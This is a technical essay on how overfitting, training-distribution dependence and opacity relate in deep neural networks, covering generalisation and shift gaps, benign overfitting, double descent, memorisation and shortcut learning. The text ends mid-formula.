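# How opacity, dependence on training data and overfitting are related in deep neural networks

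## What do opacity, dependence on training data and overfitting mean?

A deep neural network is a computer model made of many layers of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Many such networks are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a tissue scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. People often complain that they cannot see why a classifier decides as it does (opacity), that its accuracy depends on where its training data came from (dependence on training data), and that it can fit chance features of its particular training examples (overfitting).

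Engineers tend to raise opacity, dependence on training data and overfitting together. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine concerns about deep networks in automated driving, including separate entries for unrepresentative data, change in the world over time and incomprehensible behaviour. It makes sense to separate them because overfitting and dependence on the training data involve different kinds of error, while opacity concerns what people can understand.

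### How a classifier learns

Each layer of a network takes in numbers, transforms them and passes the result to the next layer. When a network classifies an image, the first layer receives the pixel values and the last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so people can read them as probabilities. If class i has score oᵢ, its probability is exp(oᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(oⱼ) over all classes j. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and chicken become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network classifies the image as a cat.

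Training requires labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct classes. A loss function puts a price on each answer. The usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class: about 0.41 if the animal above really is a cat, and about 2.41 if it is a chicken. The average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

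is the empirical risk of the classifier f, where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. Ordinary training lowers this average, and its name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets out the loop: take a small batch of examples, compute how the batch's loss would change with each parameter, move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat over the whole training set many times. What anyone actually wants is a low *risk*, the expected loss over the whole population that the examples came from. ERM lowers the quantity that people can compute in the hope that the other one follows.

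That hope fails completely for a program that stores every training photograph with its label and looks the answer up. The program makes no mistakes on the training set, but it has to guess the label of any photograph it has not stored. Developers cannot tell this program from a classifier that has found a real pattern by training error alone, so they judge classifiers on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that are not used in training.

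Because the classifier is fixed before it is tested on the held-out examples, its error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of its error rate in the population. By the calculation in *Dive into Deep Learning*, about 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even in the worst case. The estimate stays unbiased only as long as nobody uses the held-out data to choose between classifiers. If a developer designs a second model after seeing the first one's score, information from the test leaks into the design.

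### Splitting the error in use

The training distribution is the population and collection process that the training examples came from. Data from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses a dataset of breast-cancer tissue in which the task is to decide whether a small patch of a microscope slide contains tumour. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, the ID test set has 33,560 other patches from the same slides, and the OOD test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital.

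A classifier now has three error rates: on the training data, on new ID data, and on the data it meets in use. Subtracting neighbours gives two gaps. The generalisation gap is the error on new ID data minus the training error. The shift gap is the error in use minus the error on new ID data. Therefore

error in use = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap.

A hypothetical tumour classifier makes no errors on its training patches, but misclassifies 8% of held-out patches from the same hospitals and 20% of patches from a new hospital. Its generalisation gap of 8 percentage points reflects overfitting, and its shift gap of a further 12 points reflects dependence on the training distribution.

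The identity holds for any classifier because the ID error is added once and subtracted once. It does not identify causes, but it does help in deciding what to do next. More patches from the original three hospitals would probably reduce the 8 points, and there is much less reason to expect them to reduce the 12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the same division in theory, where classical results on generalisation control the difference between training error and population error under one distribution, and a change of distribution adds a further term that those results do not cover.

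Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample in a way that raises error on new ID data. A large generalisation gap is a symptom of overfitting but doesn't prove it. Suppose classifier A has 0% training error and 8% held-out error, while classifier B has 9% and 10%. A has the larger gap but is still the better classifier. Deep networks are often like A, and under some conditions they can fit even wrong labels with little increase in error on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Comparing closer and looser fits of the same model gives better evidence of overfitting. *Dive into Deep Learning* fits a linear model with 200 inputs to only 20 examples, and the training error falls while the held-out error does not. Adding a penalty on large parameters raises the training error and lowers the held-out error, so the closer fit had been raising the held-out error.

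The second gap depends on where the classifier is used. For a given training set and held-out population, a classifier has one generalisation gap, but it has a different shift gap for every hospital that might install it, and some of these can be close to zero. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic changes of hospital, camera, region or user, and found that standard training gave substantially worse results OOD than ID on each. It left out other datasets that had been examined, including object recognition for driving across locations, because their distribution changed but accuracy hardly did, and the benchmark was meant to cover shifts that cause drops. The ten datasets therefore don't show how often a shift does harm. The comparison between the two groups does show why a distribution shift (a difference between two sets of data) is separate from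 a classifier's dependence on its training distribution.

The boundary between the first and second gaps is partly a choice. In the tumour dataset, the ID test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so they share patients and staining. Patches from a new patient at one of the original hospitals might well be harder to classify, and that extra error would count towards the shift gap. Willers and colleagues warn about a similar problem in driving data, where consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a network looks better than it is when its test and training sets contain frames from the same recording.

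Even a deliberate attempt to keep the distribution fixed can fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They considered whether the drop came from chance in drawing the new images, years of tuning on the old test sets, or a real difference between the old and new distributions. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point. Tuning should have made later models lose the most, because they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, but the more accurate later models tended to lose less. That leaves the change in distribution, a shift gap in the terms above, as the main explanation.

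Definitions of "generalization gap" vary. Recht and colleagues use it for the chance component of a test result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses it for the shift gap, and *Dive into Deep Learning* writes it with the opposite sign. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by measuring three differences on the same image classifiers: between training and clean test images, between clean and degraded test images, and between training and degraded test images. The third, the total gap, is the sum of the other two. They also warn that a small total gap does not imply high accuracy, since a classifier that does badly on all three sets of images has small gaps too.

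### Three ways a distribution can shift

Write p(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with class y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

Here p(x) describes how common each input is, p(y) how common each class is, p(y|x) how likely each class is given the input, and p(x|y) how common each input is within a class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

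In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs may have to sort cartoons, which look different even though a cat is still labeled a cat. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common during an outbreak but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. This happens when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, or when a system that learned the word for soft drinks in one part of the United States is used in a region that has a different word.

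Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the terminology so inconsistent that researchers had defined covariate shift in contradictory ways. Their own definitions add a causal condition: covariate shift applies only to problems where the input determines the class, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") only to problems where the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

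A shift does not always increase the error rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. In a training population where half the patients are sick, its error is 7.5%. In a town where 5% are sick, label shift alone lowers the error to 5.25%, a shift gap of minus 2.25 points. But about half of the people the test flags in the town are healthy, compared with about one in twenty in the training population. Because the identity only covers average error, it can fail to reflect a change that matters a good deal to patients.

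Real cases are often harder to classify. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits without learning anything about the disease. The textbook classifies this as covariate shift. One could argue that p(y|x) also changed, at least for measurements that contain no real marker of the disease, because age and sickness were correlated only through the choice of donors.

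Nobody can guarantee anything about a classifier's error in use without an assumption about how the distribution of its training data relates to that of the data it is used on. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped after training, the images would look the same, but the classifier would be wrong about every image it used to get right.

### Core and spurious features

Age in the blood-test story is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that predicts the class in the training data but not in general. A core feature predicts the class in every setting of interest. Both definitions depend on which settings are of interest, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges that a proper definition is difficult. It gives the example of a bird feeder, which often appears in photographs of hummingbirds but does not imply that a hummingbird is there.

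The most familiar test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto water (ocean or lake) or land (forest) backgrounds from another (*ExMap*, 2024). The classes are waterbird and landbird, and the bird is the core feature. The background is spurious, but it usually matches the class in the training set, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Bird type and background together make four groups. *HSFM* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with ERM tend to rely on the background and do poorly on the two rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Average accuracy can hide this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

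A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. For these images, a shortcut that uses only the background would answer "waterbird" if there is water behind the bird and "landbird" otherwise. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images of each class. The rule then has 5% error on a large training set and about 5% on held-out images from the same distribution, so it has almost no generalisation gap. It has not overfitted, because the link between water and waterbirds is a real regularity of the training distribution. If each kind of bird instead appears equally often on both backgrounds, the error rises to 50%, a shift gap of 45 points. Worst-group accuracy is zero under both distributions, because the rule misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background. The rule is also not opaque, since it is a single sentence that anyone can read. Extreme dependence on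 the training distribution is therefore possible without overfitting or opacity.

### Where opacity fits

*On the opacity of deep neural networks* takes its general notion of opacity from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who calls classifiers opaque in the sense that the person who receives a decision rarely has any concrete sense of how or why it came from the inputs. The term includes inference-opacity (experts cannot say, on inspection, why the network gives this output for this input) and training-opacity (they cannot say how the training data produced the network's parameters). Opacity in this sense is different from secrecy. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a talk on artificial neural networks, starts from the puzzle that designers can know everything that goes on inside a network and still find it inexplicable.

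The error identity cannot include a term for opacity, because all three error rates depend only on which class the classifier assigns to each input. If a network with a million parameters gave the same answers as the one-sentence background rule, it would have the same training error and the same two gaps. But someone who reads the rule can predict its failure in a new place without collecting any photographs, while someone who has only the network's parameters will probably learn of the 45 points from test images, if they have the right ones, or from use. Willers and colleagues point out that weaknesses and causes of failure are hard and sometimes impossible to identify in a deep network, which hinders standard safety methods such as fault tree analysis, where engineers trace a possible failure back to its causes.

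Opacity, dependence on training data and overfitting can occur separately but may still influence one another, and the identity does not show whether they do. Overfitting might worsen dependence on the training distribution if a classifier that has fitted chance patterns in its sample keeps relying on them in every new setting. Memorisation, which means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training set, might make a network harder to understand by filling it with special cases. Opacity might be among the causes of failures, or it might only hide them from the people who could have prevented them.

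## When does fitting the training data perfectly do harm?

Deep networks often reach zero training error and still do well on held-out data, even when some of their training labels are wrong, although statistics textbooks have long described zero training error as a likely sign of overfitting. A perfect fit can be harmless, mildly harmful or ruinous, depending mostly on how noisy the labels are and how the fitted function behaves between the training examples.

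### The classical curve

Suppose an analyst fits polynomials to noisy measurements of a smooth curve. A straight line is too simple to follow the curve, so it has a high error on both the measurements used to fit it and new ones. A cubic may follow the curve well. A polynomial of degree 20 passes close to every measurement, but it also fits the noise, so its error on new measurements is high again. As the model grows, training error keeps falling, while test error (the error on held-out data) falls and then rises.

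Statistical learning theory explains the right-hand side of the U through capacity, the range of labellings a family of models can fit. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples the family can fit perfectly whatever their labels. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on 50 emails. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to sort the emails into spam and not spam, about a quadrillion, and a family with a VC dimension of 50 can match every one of these sortings. A perfect fit from such a family is weak evidence of a real pattern, because the family could have fitted labels assigned by coin toss just as well.

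If a model family's capacity is small relative to the number of examples, a theorem in learning theory guarantees that, with high probability, the training error is close to the population error for every model in the family at once, so developers can trust a low training error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a family with too much capacity only lacks a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, and may still do well on the distributions that people actually meet. The belief that a perfect fit must generalise badly is an intuition that does not follow from the theorem.

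### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and then on random ones. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. The researchers did not change the training settings, and training took only a little longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

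The architecture, its size and the training procedure were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, but the generalisation gap rose from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Those three things alone therefore can't explain good generalisation, which rules out VC dimension and uniform stability as explanations. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training, whatever the labels are. A third candidate, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, where the resulting bound on the error becomes trivial.

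Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation, meaning techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training data, could explain the result. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large parameters together raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain was useful, but the network reached most of that accuracy without either technique.

Deep neural networks had almost no training error on random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this counts against the idea that training only ever reaches simple labellings, even though a network can represent almost any. If training could reach only a small family of classifiers, the classical theory would apply to that family, and the networks would have had a high training error on random labels.

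In further runs, only some of the labels were random. The networks fitted all of these training sets perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. The networks had evidently learned whatever pattern remained while also fitting the random labels.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues extended the classical curve in 2019 by making models much larger than needed to fit the training data. Test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

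Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, use ordinary curve fitting to show how fitting the training data perfectly can do harm. They fit n noisy samples of a smooth function with p Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree.

While p is smaller than n, there is a single best fit. Adding polynomials first helps the fit follow the function and then lets it follow the noise, so test error traces the classical U. When p equals n, only one curve in the family passes through every sample. It usually has to swing widely between the samples to hit all the noisy values, and test error peaks. Once p is larger than n, infinitely many curves pass through every sample, so test error depends on which one training produces. Gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure used in ordinary training), starting from zero, ends at the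 curve with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. High-degree Legendre polynomials need larger coefficients to have the same effect, so this curve uses low degrees for the overall shape and high degrees sparingly, to reach the noisy values, and test error falls again.

A standard calculation shows how sharp the peak can be. Suppose the p features are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance and the labels contain noise of variance σ². The noise then adds, on average,

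σ²p / (n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ²n / (p − n − 1) if p > n + 1,

to the squared error on new data. With 100 examples, that is about 1σ² for 50 features, 10σ² for 90 and 98σ² for 98. On the other side of the peak it drops to 11σ² for 110 features, 1σ² for 200 and 0.1σ² for 1,000.

The peak depends on the number of examples as well as the number of features. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) points out that collecting more data can therefore make a model with a fixed number of features worse. By the formula above, noise adds about 0.5σ² to the error of a model with 150 features when it is trained on 50 examples, and about 16σ² when it is trained on 140.

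Deep networks can show the same pattern. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reports it for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with 15% wrong labels, both as the network grows and as training continues. But the peak is easy to avoid. In Nikolaou's experiments with linear models (*What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, 2026), a small penalty on large coefficients removed it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, possibly because common practices such as stopping training early suppress it. Double descent matters mainly as evidence that the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting.

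### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Test error can remain high even after a second descent. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the test error they approach as the training set grows without limit and the labels stay noisy.

| Type | Error in the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest error that any classifier could achieve | Averaging over a slowly growing number of nearby training examples |
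| Tempered | Above the lowest achievable error, but better than guessing | Copying the label of the single nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing (for numerical predictions, unlimited) | Models at the peak of double descent |

If 10% of labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour will copy a wrong label for about 10% of new inputs, and more data doesn't change that share. A vote among many neighbours outweighs the wrong labels.

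Mallinar and colleagues found that interpolating networks were tempered. They trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles, flipping a different share of the labels in each experiment. Error on clean test images rose with the share of flipped labels and did not go away as the training set grew. On a similar task with house-number digits, networks that stopped training before they had fitted the noise came close to benign behaviour. In a small simulated problem, test error was nearly optimal early in training and began to rise once training error fell below the noise level. This is fairly direct evidence that the final stage of fitting does harm when labels are noisy.

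Training error is zero in all of these cases, so it can't distinguish them. Nikolaou compares five methods on 4,096 examples with one informative feature, 16 irrelevant ones and up to 20% wrong labels. All five fit practically every training label, but their error on new inputs exceeds the lowest achievable by anywhere from 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. The worst is a single decision tree grown to full depth. The best is an artificial method that stores the training set in a look-up table but answers for any new input with a majority vote based on the informative feature, so it almost never uses the wrong labels it has memorised. Any interpolating method has to store all of the label noise, so the harm depends on how much of that noise affects its predictions on new inputs.

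Linear models can keep stored noise away from new predictions without a look-up table, under conditions that theorists have worked out exactly. Suppose there are more features than examples, and training picks the interpolating weights with the smallest sum of squares. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows that harmless fitting requires a long tail of weak directions. One measure of the tail's size after the k strongest directions is

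Rₖ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²,

which equals m if m directions of equal strength remain. The number of strong directions k must be small compared with the number of examples n, and Rₖ must be large compared with n. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives conditions of the same kind.

The mechanism resembles the look-up table. Each training example has a nearly unique combination of weak features, so small weights on those features can fit the error in its label. A new input's combination is nearly unrelated to those of the training examples, so the fitted errors mostly cancel out, while the strong directions carry the real pattern.

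A perfect fit can do harm even when there are many features. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, the noise added only 0.1σ², but the smallest-weights fit would capture on average only 10% of the squared signal. To avoid this harm, the total variance divided by λ₁ also has to be small compared with n, and here it is ten times n.

Whether overfitting is benign depends delicately on the data. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the answer can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, even for a standard variant that minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Mallinar and colleagues find that when the variances fall off as i^(−α), with α above 1, the squared error settles at ασ² instead of the minimum σ². An α of 1.5 would mean 50% more error than the minimum, however much data there is.

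### Is a preference for simple solutions enough?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this behaviour is special to deep learning or especially puzzling. The main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term:

loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. When the training points lie on a straight line, countless high-degree polynomials pass through all of them, but the line is by far the cheapest. When the points are pure noise and the misfit term has a large weight, the same model uses its high-degree terms and fits the noise perfectly. The polynomial therefore does what the networks of Zhang and colleagues did. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it makes complicated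 solutions expensive without forbidding them. In tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15.

Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly wrong CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from the similarity between inputs. The Gaussian process fits every wrong label, and its accuracy falls gradually as more labels are wrong. Wilson traces double descent back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

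The formal part of the case is a bound that has existed for decades. Give each possible classifier h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

The bound does not depend on the total number of classifiers, so a huge family does no harm as long as training ends at a classifier with a high prior weight. If the weight is 2^(−K) for a classifier that a K-bit program can describe, then 50,000 examples, zero training error and δ = 0.05 guarantee an error below 10% when K is at most about 1,440 bits, which is a very short program. But refinements of the idea give usable results, and Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. A network that has fitted random labels can't be compressed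 in this way, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for it.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that accounts like this one rely too heavily on the word "simple". The length of a description depends on the language, and for any given classifier someone can choose a language in which its description is short. The bound holds for any prior, but it is tight only if the classifiers that fit the data have high weight under the chosen prior. That is an assumption about the data, and calling it Occam's razor does not justify it.

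The objection doesn't refute Wilson's main point, because a polynomial and a Gaussian process do show the same behaviour. But it raises the unanswered question of why the solutions that training favours suit real data. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, look for the answer in the data. In photographs, brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edges, and few images are halfway between a cat and a dog. They argue that the kind of function training favours suits such images, and that networks may fail on data without this structure.

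A preference for smooth functions can even make a perfect fit harmful. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) considers every function that fits all the noisy labels and is nearly as smooth as possible, where smoothness means that the function and its derivatives up to some order are small. The paper proves, for a range of these smoothness measures, that the error stays above the lowest achievable one as the number of examples n grows and the number of input dimensions stays fixed. The gap is at least a constant that does not depend on n.

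The proof starts from the fact that each of n points spread over a fixed region has a neighbourhood with a volume of roughly 1/n. A smooth function that fits a wrong label at one point must stay near that label over much of the point's neighbourhood. More data makes each patch of wrong predictions smaller, but the number of patches grows in proportion to n, so their total volume does not shrink. A function could avoid this by having an extremely narrow spike at each wrong label, but then it would no longer be among the smoothest.

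The theorem is about smooth functions in general, and nobody has shown that trained networks meet its conditions. It is also compatible with Wilson's examples, where generalisation was reasonable but not optimal. But it counts against any general claim that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity will overfit benignly. Most of the favourable theory assumes far more input dimensions (d) than examples (n). Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result in which a two-layer network overfits benignly if d is at least of the order of n² log n. Ignoring constants, that is about seven million dimensions for 1,000 examples, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Higher dimension still helps in less extreme cases. For some common methods, Mallinar and colleagues find that the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d.

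### Where the errors go

Fitting wrong labels has another effect that average error does not show. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, describe what happens if 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set are labeled "cat". A network that fits these labels perfectly classifies roughly 30% of the dogs in the test set as cats, while the other classes are largely unaffected.

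In a more surprising version, the network was trained only to separate animals from objects. The researchers labelled 30% of the cats "object", which made 3% of all training labels wrong. The network then called about 30% of test cats objects and got most other animals right, although nothing in the labels distinguished cats from dogs. It could have ignored so little noise or spread its errors over all the animals. The wrong labels therefore raised overall error by only about three percentage points, but raised the error on cats by about 30.

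Ordinary generalisation means that a classifier's average error is about the same on training and test data. Distributional generalisation extends this to many other averages, such as the fraction of cats that the classifier labels as objects. An interpolating classifier reproduces its training labels exactly, so distributional generalisation implies that its outputs on new inputs will show the same pattern of mistakes as those labels. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this for the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. For neural networks it is a conjecture with considerable experimental support, and it depends on which subgroups the network can tell apart. If the training labels are systematically wrong about one kind of patient or product, the network is likely to repeat those mistakes on new cases of that kind, and a developer who checks only average accuracy may well miss them.

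### Why some memorisation helps

Vitaly Feldman's long-tail argument explains why a learner shouldn't ignore every unusual example in a training set, even though some have wrong labels. Many real populations contain a large number of rare types, such as uncommon breeds or unusual views of an object, and a training set may include just one example of each. A learner can't tell whether such an example is a rare type or a labelling error. Ignoring all such examples would avoid the harm from wrong labels but lose the only available information about the rare types.

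Suppose a population includes 1,000 rare types, each making up one in 10,000 cases, so that together they account for 10% of the population. In a training set of 10,000, about 37% of these types will appear exactly once, and those types will make up about 3.7% of new cases. If nothing else in the data reveals their class, a classifier that memorises the single examples can get many of these new cases right, while one that does not fit them will get most wrong. Memorisation here lowers the error on new data, so it is not overfitting if that term means fitting that raises this error. The benefit depends on a long tail of rare types and on labels that are mostly correct.

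*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a related problem in which a network must both learn a rule and memorize exceptions. English speakers, for example, use a rule to get from "jump" to "jumped" but have to remember "went". In the model, most training labels follow a fixed rule and a fraction ε are random "facts". A fact agrees with the rule half the time by chance, so during training the facts are equivalent to wrong labels on a share ε/2 of the examples. The scoring differs because it counts failures to recall the facts as well as errors on new inputs that follow the rule.

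Fitting the training data less closely can improve performance on the rule but worsen recall, and the severity of this trade-off depends on the model. In an experiment based on CIFAR-10, methods with fixed features still faced the trade-off, while deeper networks that learned their own features kept their recall and generalised better. The recall test uses the original training inputs, so it does not show that memorising one rare case helps with the next, a claim that rests on the long-tail argument.

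### Overfitting to a reused test set

Developers can also overfit to data that they never train on. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in two equally common classes, and a developer creates about 1,000 classifiers that answer by tossing a coin for each image. The developer scores them all on the test set and reverses the answers of any that score below 50%. The classifiers now average about 50.4%, and a majority vote among them scores about 60% on the same test set. On new images, the vote is right half the time. No network has fitted any training data, but using test scores to decide which answers to reverse has fitted the vote to chance matches between the coin tosses and the test labels.

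In ordinary research, repeatedly tuning models on the same test set seems to do little harm. The drop in accuracy that Recht and colleagues found on their new test sets seems to have come mainly from a change in distribution, not from years of tuning on the old ones. The competition site Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it splits its test data into two parts, usually from the same source. Competitors see their scores on one part while they work, and the other part determines the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

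Rohlfs gives a much higher figure for popular ImageNet classifiers, attributing errors on 20% or more of test cases to overfitting. That figure is the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on separately collected images, so it combines the generalisation gap with any gap due to distribution shift and provides little evidence about the reuse of test sets.

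## Why does accuracy fall when the data come from somewhere else?

The background shortcut for Waterbirds fails in a new setting even without overfitting, and trained networks can fail in the same way. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) rewards every feature that predicts the label in the training distribution, even if that feature doesn't predict it elsewhere. Training also tends to pick up the easiest features first, and when many solutions do equally well on held-out data, chance affects which one training produces.

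### Failure without overfitting

Doctors sometimes draw ink around a skin lesion they suspect is cancerous. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a lesion classifier that relied strongly on these marks. The doctor who made a mark may have known things the photograph does not show, so the best classifier for the training distribution has to use the ink. But the ink will be missing if the classifier is used to help the doctor decide which lesions are suspicious.

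Suppose that half of all lesions are cancerous and that shape alone gives the right diagnosis for 85% of cancerous lesions and 85% of harmless ones. Suppose also that there is ink around 95% of the cancerous lesions and 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented. If shape and ink are independent within each class, the most accurate rule follows the ink whenever ink and shape disagree. For example, the odds that an unmarked lesion with a cancerous shape is harmless are 0.95 × 0.15 to 0.05 × 0.85, or more than three to one. The ink rule has 5% error on the training distribution, while a rule based on shape has 15%. In a clinic where nobody has marked the lesions yet, the ink rule classifies every lesion as harmless and misses every cancer, while the shape rule still has 15% error.

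Like the background shortcut, the ink rule has no generalisation gap. It is the best rule for photographs from the original clinics, so collecting more of them would not reveal a better one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test sets often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout development. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds in a mathematical model that relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on new ID data but not on data where the spurious and core features are independent.

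Many machine-learning papers would say that the lesion classifier has overfitted. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) documents this usage. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) likewise defines a "generalization gap" as the loss on a shifted distribution minus the training loss, which includes both the generalisation gap and the shift gap.

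### Simplicity bias

In the lesion example, the spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature does. In many other image tasks the core feature is enough, since people can recognise a bird without seeing the background. Networks may still use the background because of simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to favour simple features even when more complicated ones predict the label equally well.

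Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates most pictures with a simple boundary, but it fails for polar bears. Shape works almost every time but needs a more complicated boundary. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature.

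In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Images in one class always had a zero and a car, and those in the other had a one and a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard architectures trained on the stacked images reached 100%. The researchers then randomised one half at a time so that it no longer matched the class. Randomising the photographs had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, but randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, which showed that the networks had relied entirely on the digits.

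The result was the same on synthetic data with one simple feature and 249 complicated ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complicated ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so neither network size nor a lack of data had kept them from learning those features before. Shah and colleagues also prove, for one such dataset and networks with a single hidden layer, that training puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature.

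The bias can also hurt accuracy on new ID data. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the correct label 95% of the time and the complicated ones always did. Networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they had presumably fitted many of the training examples for which the simple feature gave the wrong label, but in ways that did not carry over to new examples.

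Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why classifiers use spurious features even in tasks that look easy to learn. One of the two causes they identify is statistical, and a small calculation shows how it can work. Let a core feature c, equal to +1 or −1, always match the class, and let a background feature b match it 95% of the time. A linear classifier computes the score

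w₁c + w₂b

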